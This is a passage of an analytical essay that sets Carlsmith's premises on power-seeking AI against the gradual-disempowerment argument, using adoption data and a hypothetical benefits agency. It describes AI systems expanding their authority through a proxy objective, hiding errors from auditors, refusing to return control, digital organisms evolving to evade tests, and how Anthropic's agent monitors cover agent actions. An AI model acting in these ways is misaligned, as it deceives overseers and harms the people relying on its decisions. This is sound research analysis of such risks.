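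Millidge's conclusion is milder than his title suggests. He expects the transition to last many decades or even centuries, and he thinks people will probably live much better during it than they do now. He also expects human political power to outlast human economic power. So his essay supports the case for relative disempowerment in the economy, but he is undecided about absolute disempowerment, because it depends on how fiercely AI systems compete and whether they seek the same resources as people.

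Even if humans kept all the capital, most people might not benefit. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* discusses the economist Thomas Piketty's observation that large fortunes tend to grow faster than small ones. For example, the biggest American university endowments earned higher returns than smaller ones from 1980 to 2010, which Piketty attributes to better money managers and a wider choice of investments. If a few thousand families owned the AI economy, humanity would not have lost control to machines, but nearly everyone would still have lost their influence.

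Millidge thinks governments will probably redistribute much of the surplus, because the welfare state has been growing for a long time. That would keep people fed, but Kulveit and colleagues' point about the shifted burden is that people could still lose influence, since they would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Dependence on the state does not always cost people their influence, however. Pensioners in many democracies live largely on public money, and politicians court them because they vote. But those countries still need workers, soldiers and taxpayers, and Kulveit and colleagues doubt that votes would count for as much in a country that needed none of these.

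## Premises 1 and 2: which systems receive authority, and why

In most of the routes to disempowerment that *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al.) describes, people lose influence because they stop doing the work, and the internal workings of the systems that replace them hardly matter. A purchasing clerk replaced by software, for example, loses his job whether or not the software can plan. Premises 1 and 2 of the six-premise argument, however, are about APS systems, which plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer it. If people could hand over much of the economy and the state to systems without these properties, humanity might lose its influence even if premise 1 or premise 2 were false.

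### Delegation to systems that do not plan

In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues pointed out that algorithms for product recommendation, trading and logistics already made some economic decisions, though individual people still guided most economic activity. None of these algorithms has to be an APS system. A recommendation algorithm can determine which books a million shoppers see just by predicting what they will buy, without modeling what would happen if someone tried to switch it off.

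Carlsmith accepts that AI could spread in this way. Translating languages and classifying proteins do not seem to require planning, at least at the level machines had reached in 2021. Specialised systems, like specialised factory workers, may have less need to see the big picture, and fear of dangerous systems might push developers towards other kinds. He expects any APS systems to operate among many other kinds of AI system, which may have large effects of their own, and thinks APS systems may never be very important.

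Carlsmith would find it "a substantial source of comfort" if APS systems turned out not to be uniquely useful, because a system that does not plan has no reason to collect power. Kulveit and colleagues' concern would remain, because an employer who no longer needs workers has less reason to listen to them, whatever has replaced them. In Korinek and Suh's model of wages, machines are just capital that performs tasks, and wages still collapse.

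Disempowerment could go only so far without premise 1, though. If AI never beats the best humans at strategy, research or persuasion, people would still run the large companies and command the armies. AI might take most ordinary jobs, and most people might lose their leverage, but some would keep theirs. A small group holding nearly all the power could be a terrible outcome, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. To displace the people at the top as well, AI would have to be good at the tasks Carlsmith lists under advanced capability.

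AI does not need to outperform the best humans to replace them. A board might replace a brilliant chief executive with a merely competent system because it costs very little and decides in seconds. In principle, a society could fill even its most powerful positions with systems below the threshold in premise 1. This probably would not last long, since a rival that combined cheap software with a few brilliant people would have an advantage.

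Premise 2 could fail more easily, because people might be able to build APS systems but get everything they want from collections of narrower ones. Carlsmith's 2021 credences imply a 20% chance that premise 2 is false if premise 1 is true, and a 48% chance (1 − 0.65 × 0.80) that at least one of the two is false. So it matters a good deal whether delegation could disempower people in those cases.

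### A chief executive made of parts

Carlsmith has a reply to the idea that collections of narrow systems would fall outside his argument. He imagines a company that wants to automate the long-term planning done by its chief executive, and suggests that the best way to do this might be to combine several systems, none of which is an APS system:

- One predicts how a plan would affect the company's long-term earnings.
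- One generates plans that the first system expects to lead to high earnings.
- One predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical.
- One breaks the plan into tasks and assigns them to further systems.

The combined system tries to raise earnings by legal and ethical means, although no single component does. It chooses plans because of the earnings they would bring and then carries them out, so it engages in agentic planning under Carlsmith's definitions, which allow a planner to consist of parts that do not plan. Carlsmith thinks that the system also has strategic awareness. This is plausible if the first component forecasts well, since forecasting a company's earnings well requires understanding what would happen if it bought a rival, lobbied a minister or doubled its computing power.

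This weakens the claim that premise 2 would fail because firms will prefer narrow tools. An incentive to automate the chief executive's job is an incentive to build an APS system, even if the buyer thinks of it as four separate products. The designers in the example set out to automate planning, but Carlsmith also mentions that modular systems could interact and produce agent-like behaviour nobody planned. A company might buy a forecasting tool one year and a scheduling tool the next, connect them, and end up with something close to his example.

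People have often argued that machines will need a certain ability to do a task because humans use it. Carlsmith himself is cautious about such arguments and thinks their track record is "quite poor". One might have expected the strategy game StarCraft to require high-level planning, but it was unclear whether AlphaStar, a program that played it very well, planned at all. Software might one day run a company by something closer to reflex than planning.

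The reply also works better for executives than for administrators. Consider an office that pays disability benefits, where one program reads the applications, another estimates the risk of fraud, and a third writes the letters. Together they decide whether thousands of people can pay their rent. But none of the programs compares plans for reaching an objective or models what would follow from gaining power, and adding more programs of the same sort would not turn the office into an APS system. A state could delegate a lot of its work this way without that delegation falling under premises 1 and 2.

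The reply also does not extend from the firm to the whole economy, because an economy made up entirely of automated firms would contain many planners but would not itself have an objective or choose a plan. Much of what worries Kulveit and colleagues happens at this level, where markets reward firms for behaviour that leaves people with less and less influence. Even if every firm were an APS system pursuing the goals its owners gave it, the overall result could still be one that no person or machine had planned.

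### When a firm counts as an AI system

Organisations will mix people and software for a long time, and only a few of Carlsmith's remarks, all in footnotes, help to classify them. In one, he counts agents made up "in central part" of humans as human, including nations, corporations and parent-teacher organisations, and adds that this does not make them harmless. In another, he says that human abilities and values constrain today's corporations in ways that would not apply to a fully non-human one. He wrote these notes to explain a general contrast between human and non-human agents, so it would be wrong to treat them as a considered view of firms run by AI.

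Suppose a freight company employs 400 drivers and mechanics. Software sets the prices, hires and dismisses the drivers and picks which rivals to buy, and one human director signs whatever it recommends. People are central to the company by headcount, but hardly any of them have a say in what it does. In a footnote about people who perform sub-tasks inside a modular system, Carlsmith writes that if a person's work does not meaningfully constrain the behaviour of the whole, it may make no difference whether a person or a machine does it. By this standard, the freight company is in effect an AI system that employs people. It would be a human company using software if the director regularly turned down recommendations.

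This standard is difficult to apply from outside. A director who signs everything may have read every recommendation and agreed, or may have stopped reading. An organisation could also cross the threshold without installing new software if its staff check less than they used to.

The classification matters less for premises 1 and 2 than one might think. Premise 1 is about what people will be able to build, and premise 2 is about their incentives, so fully automated firms could make both true even if most of the loss of influence happened in organisations that still counted as human. The composite chief executive therefore gives us a reason to expect APS systems in a world of widespread delegation, but it does not show that they would be what disempowers people there.

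*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two of its four authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people will have to compete with mixed teams, made up of people who use AI assistants, before they have to compete with autonomous AI agents. If these teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less faithfully, they could win, and economically and culturally important work would drift away from what people value while people were still doing it. Under Carlsmith's headcount-like criterion, such a team would count as human.

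Carlsmith does not expect the mixed stage to be stable. He thinks it would be useful for people to keep some sub-tasks, including oversight, as a check on the rest. But as AI systems become faster and more sophisticated, people would increasingly slow them down, which would create pressure to automate completely. Kulveit and colleagues make a very similar prediction about firms that insist on human oversight. If both are right, more and more delegation will go to composite systems that meet the APS definition. Influence that people lose before then would still fall outside that definition.

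### Building a system and widening its authority

Premise 2 concerns incentives to build and deploy APS systems, while Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures on people who already have AI systems and are deciding what to delegate to them. The two are connected because developers build what customers will pay for. Carlsmith quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued in 2018 that people really want to make money and reach their destination, not to get excellent advice about which stock to buy or which road to take. If Branwen is right, the wish to delegate is one of the better reasons to believe premise 2.

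The connection does not hold in the other direction. A country could have strong incentives to build APS systems and deploy thousands of them, but still require a person to approve each large purchase and each arrest. Premise 2 would be true there, but people would lose much less influence than in a country that dropped those requirements.

Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where an AI system moves out of development and testing into a position of real-world influence, including influence through people who follow its instructions. He acknowledges that deployment can also be an ongoing process in which many separate decisions each give a system somewhat more influence, and he mentions GPT-3, an early large language model that OpenAI first opened to a few users and then offered through limited access. For simplicity, he treats deployment as a discrete point, like a product launch.

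This does little to weaken his own argument, because he wants to know whether somebody will release a system that later seeks power, and one release is enough for that. He also considers what happens after the launch. In one passage he imagines that scientists have engineered chimpanzees that are more intelligent than humans and will do intellectual work in return for food and entertainment. The chimps can design vaccines and help people win Senate races, and people who refuse their help lose to those who accept it. The scientists keep the chimps under control at first, but as people around the world use them for more and more purposes, the chimps encounter new temptations and opportunities to seize power.

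In gradual disempowerment, wider use of AI systems would matter even if the systems never sought power. The main thing to know about a system is then how much authority it has, which can't be determined from its launch date. Two hospitals might start using the same diagnostic system on the same day. Five years later, one might use it for second opinions, while the other might no longer employ any doctor capable of overruling it. Treating deployment as a single event misses this difference.

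The simplification also makes it easier to treat the decision as one party's. Carlsmith assumes for convenience that the people deciding on deployment agree, and that they are choosing between releasing a system and alternatives such as testing it further, retraining it or scrapping it. After the launch, thousands of managers, doctors and officials decide whether to rely on the system a little more, and each sees only a small part of the effect. Scrapping it may also become unrealistic once an institution has lost the staff who used to do the work.

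Carlsmith's account of what would discourage people from deploying a system has a similar limitation, because all the deterrents he lists come from the possibility that the system will seek power against its designers' wishes. People might release an AI system for profit, power, prestige or scientific excitement, to solve social problems or to keep up with a competitor. They might hold back because unreliable products sell badly, because they could face lawsuits or regulators, or because a disaster could harm their families or society. Carlsmith's diagram sets out the perceived costs and benefits of deploying a system that will seek power in this way and one that will not, but it marks the costs of deploying the safe system as "Not discussed".

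A report on power-seeking can reasonably leave out the harms from safe systems, but those harms include the effects of delegation. Delegating to a safe system can still take away people's skills, jobs and leverage over employers and governments. Most of these losses fall on people other than those who decide to use the system.

Carlsmith compares risky systems to carbon emissions, because it can be rational for each company to deploy one even if society as a whole would be better off without it. The comparison fits delegation at least as well. A shipping company that automates its dispatch office keeps the savings, while the small decline in workers' bargaining power is spread across everyone who works for a living. But Carlsmith warns against relying too much on such reasoning. Pharmaceutical companies compete intensely and have not abandoned safety, possibly because regulation, liability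 and market forces prevent it. These protections work best when a victim can point to an injury, so it is less clear that they would do much about a slow loss of influence.

### What the figures from software work measure

Most figures on AI adoption measure how much people use AI. The authority they give it is harder to measure, but software development offers one way, because programmers record who wrote each change and who checked it. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. An AI tool that writes the change does work for the programmer, but one that replaces the reviewer also takes over part of the decision about what goes into the product.

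*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies these records at a mid-sized software company, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The paper compares the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

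| Pull requests at the company | Before | By April 2026 | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted per active developer per month | 21 | 44 | Output |
| Labelled by the company as AI-authored | Near 0% | About 90% | Use |
| Reviewed by an automated AI reviewer | About 19% | About 84% | Use, in a role that used to be human |
| Reviewed by at least one person other than the author | 89% | 68% | Human checking |
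| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% | Human checking |
| Approved by people without any comment | About 50% | About 50% | Human checking, possibly nominal |

The output target led to a change in reviewing. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as much to do. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many without comment as before. By the end, roughly a third of pull requests had no review by a second person.

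The growth was also gradual. Under the researchers' stricter model, starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and by April 2026 the estimated gain was 46%. Most of the difference was associated with accumulated use. The researchers do not claim that accumulated use caused all of it, partly because developers who produce more also accumulate more AI-written code. Still, a study that recorded only when each developer adopted the tools would have missed most of the change.

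Human review is the closest measure of authority in these data, but an imperfect one. A human developer was still responsible for each pull request, and the company could bring back full review if it accepted slower work or found more reviewers. The merge rate stayed almost flat and the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, which He and colleagues interpret as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Perhaps much of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But these measures miss design flaws and incidents, and if nothing visibly goes wrong, people have little reason to ask who is making the decisions. The company paid for AI tools without usage limits and encouraged their use, so the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

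A wider sample suggests that they are right about this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. By the end of the period, 17% of pull requests contained traceable use of AI, far below the 90% at He and colleagues' company, though some AI use leaves no trace. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without signs of AI, the same as in early 2024, before agentic coding tools. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, human review fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

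The most detailed figures from inside an AI company come from the R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published in September 2026. The index rates Anthropic's AI research and development work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that by August, Claude was leading 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading", or AL4, means that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. None was at AL5, where an AI system would find a problem, devise a solution, and test and deploy it without human help.

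So the index measures a limited kind of delegation. Someone at Anthropic still chooses the problem, but at AL4 Claude makes many of the decisions about how to solve it. These agents are also much closer to being APS systems than recommendation algorithms are. They make and carry out plans, and as language models they probably understand a good deal about power. Carlsmith already doubted in 2021 that a system trained on internet text could remain ignorant of its strategic situation. Whether these agents outperform the best humans at enough tasks is debatable. In AI research, at least, people seem unlikely to limit large-scale delegation to systems that do not plan.

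Anthropic's 26% figure calls for caution because Claude models assessed Claude's own role. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded the level of automation. If the models systematically overstate or understate Claude's role, the index will be wrong in the same direction.

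METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had found weaknesses in Anthropic's earlier evidence. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommended larger samples, different framing and more detailed answer options for the company's internal surveys of model use. Relying on work records avoids some problems with surveys, but outsiders still cannot easily check the result. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires direct evidence from within the companies.

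Anthropic also disclosed how it monitors its agents. Mint reported that around 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. A second system checks finished work and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a human. Employees also supervise agents during their own work, but dedicated human monitoring covers only a tiny fraction of what the agents do, and automated systems select that fraction. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* adds that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company, as it did for He and colleagues' reviewers.

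Data from Anthropic's customers cover many more kinds of work but are less informative about authority. Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 found that 77% of business use through its programming interface followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai, its chat service. A business can automate an entire task without giving up any decision it cares about, as when a retailer has Claude translate 10,000 product descriptions. Automation can therefore grow without users giving Claude more authority, even if, as eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* described it, more of them trust Claude to complete entire tasks. A later Anthropic report added a measure of how much autonomy users give Claude, which is closer to a measure of authority. Anthropic also reported that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a human longer, which should limit delegation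 of longer tasks while this remains true.

Figures on how much people use AI agents, or how long the agents run, don't directly measure how much authority the agents have. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 users of Claude Code, its programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026, and mentioned that users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Another Anthropic study, quoted on the website Ftrain, compared METR's estimate that a model could do tasks taking a human nearly five hours with the time Claude Code works before it stops, which was only about 42 minutes even at the 99.9th percentile. This gap doesn't show that people closely restrict their agents. Anthropic warns against comparing the two numbers directly, because METR's figure measures how long a human would need, not how long the model runs.

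### Politics and personal decisions

Delegation in politics is harder to measure, because reading out a speech drafted by a machine looks the same as reading out one's own. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis suggesting that members of the British House of Commons use AI assistants to help write their speeches. This gives the assistants no formal authority, since the members still decide how to vote. It could still affect their decisions if they used to work out what they thought about a bill by drafting the speech.

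In their own study, Sharma and colleagues looked for a similar effect in private life by analysing 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai from one week in December 2025. One Claude model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest on three scales. The first scale, for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, has little to do with delegation, but the other two concern handing over authority. "Value judgment distortion potential" is high when a user leaves moral judgements to the AI, and "action distortion potential" is high when a user lets it make personal decisions that depend on the user's values. In one group of conversations, users asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner, sent the messages with little or no change, and came straight back for the next one.

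Each of the three forms occurred at a severe level in only one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 conversations. At the researchers' illustrative figure of 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases of each form daily. Moderate or severe potential of any form appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in below 1% of those about software development. The people who delegate the most work to AI may therefore not be the ones who hand over the most personal authority.

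The study mostly measures the potential for harm, because a transcript rarely contains evidence of what the person did afterwards or came to regret. The researchers found signs of users acting against their own values in 0.018% of conversations, and think the true rate is probably higher. A model rated the conversations, though its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time. The researchers examined each conversation separately and used data from only one company's consumer service, so they could not determine whether anyone had permanently lost the ability to decide alone.

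Separate data from conversations with user feedback suggest that moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers do not know why. The models may have changed, or the users who give feedback, or how much those users trust AI.

In the same feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more often than to conversations in general. In a separate test on artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes preferred the more disempowering answer. Sharma and colleagues suggest that training on people's short-term preferences may be a weak point, but they also consider the possibility that people really like to defer. Either way, a company could end up with an assistant that takes over more of its users' decisions by giving them what they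 rate highly, even if the assistant is not an APS system.

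## Premises 3 and 4: whether authority given freely counts as power-seeking

An AI assistant that ends up making its users' decisions because they like its answers has gained influence, but it has not obviously sought it. This difference matters for premises 3 and 4 because both concern systems that seek power against their designers' wishes. Premise 3 is about how hard it is to avoid building such systems, and premise 4 is about the damage they do. If authority that people hand over willingly counts as power that a system has sought, Carlsmith's argument already covers much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear. If it does not, people could keep losing influence even if both premises were false.

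### What the definition requires

Carlsmith defines misaligned power-seeking as an active effort to gain or keep power that an AI's designers did not intend and that results from faulty objectives.

Ordinary delegation meets none of these conditions. When a ministry buys software to answer letters from the public, for example, the software has done nothing to get the job, its makers built it for this purpose, and its objective is to answer letters well.

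None of the conditions concerns whether people agree to give up the authority. A system could therefore seek power in a misaligned way and get all of it through voluntary agreements. Carlsmith thinks that a misaligned system's main route to power could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as providing valuable goods and services. He also considers it possible that such systems would eventually operate in the open, with some people supporting or tolerating them. Taking power by force doesn't necessarily make a system misaligned either. If a general commissions robots to arrest the members of parliament, and the robots do so, they have taken power from people who never agreed to it, but they are not misaligned, because they did what their designers wanted.

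Under the definition, only the designers' intentions matter. This causes some trouble because, in many cases of delegation, one company designs the system, a hospital or ministry buys it, and patients or citizens live with the results. A system could do exactly what its designers intended while gaining authority the buyer never meant to give it.

### One benefits agency, four systems

Suppose an agency's 2,000 caseworkers each decide five disability claims a day, 10,000 in all, until the agency buys an AI system to do the work. Assume that this is an APS system, so it can plan and understands what authority would do for it, because premises 3 and 4 apply only to APS systems.

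In the first version of the story, the system returns its authority whenever someone asks. Two years after the purchase, the minister decides that people should rule on appeals, and the system passes the files back with notes on each case. This is not misaligned power-seeking, even if the system misreads certain medical certificates and wrongly refuses some claims, since it was trying to decide them correctly. People might suffer badly from such mistakes, but Carlsmith would call them failures of competence.

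In the second version, the same system has run the agency for ten years. The agency has let most of its caseworkers go and stopped training new ones, and its rulebook has grown to thousands of pages because the system could handle them. When the minister asks for the appeals back, the system hands them over the same day. But nobody left at the agency knows how to decide them, so two weeks later the minister returns them to the system.

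The system is the same in both versions, but the agency's ability to use the authority it gets back has changed. A copy taken from the first agency and installed in the second would respond to every request in the same way. Carlsmith's notion of alignment concerns how a system responds to its inputs, so no refinement of it could distinguish the two cases. The system in the second agency could even be *fully* PS-aligned, meaning it would not engage in misaligned power-seeking in any physically possible situation.

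In the third version, the system recommends expanding its own role. The agency wants accurate payments, but the designers train the system on something easier to measure, the share of claims it closes without human help. At each annual review, the system proposes to take over another task, first appeals, then fraud investigations, then drafting new rules. The agency accepts each proposal because the arguments for it are good.

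This is an example of what Carlsmith calls a problem with proxies, in which the objective usually correlates with what the designers want but can differ from it. He mentions railway builders who are paid per mile of track and so have a reason to lay track that nobody needs. A system can learn to control things without being directly rewarded for it. When OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide and seek in a simulated world, it rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them. Both teams learned to move blocks and ramps and lock them in place. Carlsmith notes that the trainers were not trying to discourage this, and that it is unclear how much planning the agents did.

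The agency's system meets all three conditions if it makes its proposals in order to raise its score. It is trying to gain authority, its designers wanted accurate payments instead, and its faulty objective explains why it is trying. So authority can count as the result of misaligned power-seeking even when people give it freely and for reasons they find convincing.

The proposals alone would not reveal this, because a system with a good objective might also recommend taking over the appeals if it would decide them better. Carlsmith acknowledges that systems with unproblematic objectives have reasons to seek some forms of power, and says that the objectives can determine which forms are acceptable. To tell the two systems apart, the agency would need to know whether the system would still propose taking over the appeals if that made payments less accurate. It could test this by offering the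 system tasks that it does badly.

It also matters whether the system's designers intended the proposals. Suppose the company that makes the system earns more when the agency uses it more, and so designs it to recommend its own expansion. The agency would receive the same proposals and accept them for the same reasons, but this would not be misaligned power-seeking, because the designers intended it. Carlsmith could group this case with scenarios in which AI gives power to the wrong people, which he leaves out of his estimate. That is consistent, but then two agencies could lose control in the same way while only one of them has the problem that premises 3 and 4 describe.

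In the fourth version, the system hides information to keep its role. The agency took some cases back because of an earlier report of wrongly refused claims. When auditors next ask about errors, the system reports only those that claimants have already discovered and appealed. This is clearly power-seeking, since Carlsmith's examples include both lying and resisting people's attempts to monitor the system. He also assumes that designers generally do not intend lying. The classification would change only if the missing errors had another explanation, such as a bug in the reporting software.

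| The system | Actively tries to gain or keep power | Against its designers' intentions | Because of faulty objectives | Misaligned power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns its authority on request | No | No | No | No |
| Would return it, but the staff can no longer run the agency | No | Debatable | No | No |
| Recommends a wider role because of a badly chosen objective | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
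| Recommends a wider role because its maker wants to sell more | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hides errors to keep its role | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The agency that has lost its caseworkers comes closest to what Kulveit and colleagues describe. It would still have lost them if safe APS systems turned out to be easy to build, which would make premise 3 false. It might even lose them sooner. Carlsmith expects poor alignment to hold back sales. If developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, he expects them to have trouble making the robots profitable. Better alignment would remove that obstacle, and customers would have less reason to keep staff who could take over from the machines.

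### Reliance, foresight and intention

Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include increasing human reliance on AI systems and weakening human institutions and their capacity to respond. Delegation can have both effects, as it did at the agency without caseworkers. But Carlsmith lists these as things that AI systems might be *trying* to do, and says that they count only where they are unintended. If reliance grows because the system is good at its job, the system has not tried to increase it.

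It can be hard in practice to tell power-seeking from authority given freely. Suppose a trainee asks the system why it rejected a claim. The system could explain the rule, or it could correct the claim, which is quicker. If it always corrects the claim, the trainees never learn the rules, and the agency relies on the system more each year. This would be power-seeking if the system withheld the explanation because a trainee who understood the rules might replace it, but not if it was only trying to save time.

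In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, Carlsmith used a similar test for takeovers. He assumed that an AI system is trying to take over the world, or joining in a takeover, only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will help cause one. He also assumed the attempt has a realistic chance of success from the system's point of view, though he was willing to relax both assumptions. On this test, the system that hides its errors to keep its place at a benefits agency is probably not seeking a takeover, though it is seeking power under the 2021 definition. Misaligned power-seeking therefore covers much more than attempted takeovers, but it does not cover the agency without caseworkers.

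The requirement that a system make an active effort is also less clear-cut than it seems. Carlsmith cites an account of simulated evolution by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms copied themselves. His program tested each mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop copying themselves until it was over. When Ofria randomised the test conditions, they evolved to only sometimes perform the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them still passed the test.

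Presumably none of these organisms planned to deceive anyone. Something similar could happen with delegation if agencies tend to renew the contracts of AI systems whose reports cause the least trouble. After a few rounds, most of the systems in use might under-report their errors without ever having chosen to hide anything. For the claimants, this would be as bad as deliberate concealment. Carlsmith's definition would probably not cover it, since such a system is unlikely to be making an active effort to keep its role. This resembles one of the worries about markets, where systems that make themselves hard to replace could spread without having that aim.

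Intention is the hardest condition to apply. Carlsmith admits he doesn't know exactly how "intended" relates to "foreseen". AlphaGo's designers did not foresee each of its moves, but at a higher level they intended it to play well. Carlsmith also counts power-seeking as unintended if an AI's designers expected it but did not want it.

The loss of the agency's caseworkers raises both difficulties. The director intended each round of staff cuts she approved, but may never have intended the total. Or perhaps a report warned her that within ten years nobody would be able to replace the system, and she went ahead because the savings were large. In that case she foresaw the result without wanting it, and by analogy with Carlsmith's example we could call it unintended. This is why the table entry is "debatable". However, the classification is the same either way, because the system made no effort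 to gain power and its objectives were not at fault. A generous reading of "unintended" is therefore not enough to bring Kulveit and colleagues' scenario under the definition.

Sometimes designers may have no relevant intention. Carlsmith gives the example of a robot's reaction to an asteroid impact, which its designers may never have considered. The designers of the benefits system may likewise never have considered what it should do once the last caseworker retired. Carlsmith suggests that "unwanted", or "would be unwanted", might work better in such cases, but he decides against using "unwanted" throughout because people don't want capability failures either. He might want AlphaStar to play StarCraft better, for example, but its failure to do so isn't a sign of bad objectives.

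He rejects "catastrophic" as well. Some catastrophic behaviour does not grow the way power-seeking does, and some dangerous power-seeking may be catastrophic only in combination with other cases. Elsewhere he says it might become necessary to drop talk of alignment and consider unintended behaviour, or even just catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source. That would bring his premises closer to gradual disempowerment, but the argument would lose some of its support. He expects misaligned systems to seek power because power is useful for nearly any objective, and that gives no reason to expect a catastrophe from systems that have good objectives and do as they are told.

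### When nobody asks for the authority back

Premise 3 concerns only practical PS-alignment, which depends on the inputs that a system actually receives. This has an odd consequence for delegation.

Suppose the agency's system would refuse to give up the appeals if asked and would lock the staff out of the files. The agency has no caseworkers to take the appeals over, so the minister never asks. If nothing else triggers this behavior, the system never engages in misaligned power-seeking and is therefore practically PS-aligned. A second agency might have a system that would hand everything over as soon as anyone asked. Since nobody asks there either, the two systems behave identically for as long as both agencies exist.

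So the less able people are to take authority back, the less often they will ask for it, and the fewer chances a system will have to show that it would resist. In this respect, delegation could make premise 4 less likely to come true, even though people would have lost control. This is not reassuring, because if a crisis forced the minister to ask after all, the refusal would come when the agency was least able to do anything about it.

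An agency could guard against this by taking back a random tenth of its claims each year and having people decide them. This would test the system and keep some caseworkers in practice. The agency's budget office would probably regard these caseworkers as an unnecessary expense, particularly if the system had never refused to return claims when asked.

### Could people contain the harm?

Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because a capable AI system that sought power would work actively against anyone trying to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up. Pathogens and computer viruses are closer to power-seeking AI, because selection or design has made them good at copying themselves, but they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence.

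He accepts that AI systems that do not seek power could cause a lot of harm. But he thinks that the power they already have limits this harm, and that they will not try to keep that power when people want to stop them. He therefore finds it much harder to see why people would fail to notice, contain and correct the problem before it reached an existential scale.

This is convincing for the grid controller that favours town A over town B, because the worst it can do is leave town B without electricity, and engineers can switch it off. It is less convincing if the system already has a great deal of power. A few mistakes in the benefits agency could leave thousands of people unable to pay their rent. If similar systems ran the tax office, the courts, the banks and the power stations, the limit would still exist, but it would be so high that they could do enormous harm without gaining any more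 power.

The other half of the argument is that these systems will not resist when people try to stop them. How much this helps depends on what happens after the systems stop. Suppose the agency has kept 100 of its 2,000 caseworkers, and they can decide 500 claims a day. If the agency switches the system off, 9,500 claims a day go undecided, and after 30 working days 285,000 people are waiting. Now suppose the agency discovers that the system wrongly refuses 1,000 claims a day, or one in ten. With 2,000 caseworkers, it could switch the system off with little disruption, but with 100, doing so would leave far more people without money than leaving the system on. The agency might therefore keep a system that everyone knew to be faulty, even though the system did not resist being switched off.

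The agency could train new caseworkers, but how quickly depends on how many experienced ones remain. If each caseworker can train two others a year, the number triples every year, so the agency would go from 100 to 2,700 in three years. Starting with ten, it would need five years to pass 2,000, and with none it would have to find teachers elsewhere. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why the last few people who can do a job matter much more than their share of the work suggests.

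Carlsmith could reasonably reply that a system that does not resist would probably help the agency rebuild its staff. It could explain its decisions to trainees, simplify the rulebook and keep paying claims in the meantime. The agency could also retrain the system or replace it with a better one, without going back to human caseworkers. Losing the caseworkers would then make correction slow and expensive, but not impossible. I think this reply works for one agency in a country where plenty of people still understand benefits law.

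It works less well if many institutions have done the same thing at once, because there would be few experts to borrow from elsewhere and replacing one AI system with another would not return authority to people. It would also matter whether the systems told anyone what was happening without being asked, and whether people could still reverse the process after several decades.

### Noticing the problem and wanting to correct it

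Carlsmith expects people to notice, contain and correct a problem that doesn't resist them. The agency might struggle even to notice one, because people who no longer decide claims gradually lose the ability to recognise a bad decision. Claimants would still complain, but some might not know that the system had decided their claims wrongly, and the agency would need someone to check the complaints. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight would work, because AI systems' work may be too extensive, fast and complex for people to follow. People can question a human official, but they might need more AI to review an AI system's decisions.

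The agency might also not know when it had gone too far, because each dismissal of a caseworker would look much like the one before. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to distinguish AI that usefully adds to people's abilities from AI that displaces their influence. They also don't know at what points the loss of influence becomes critical.

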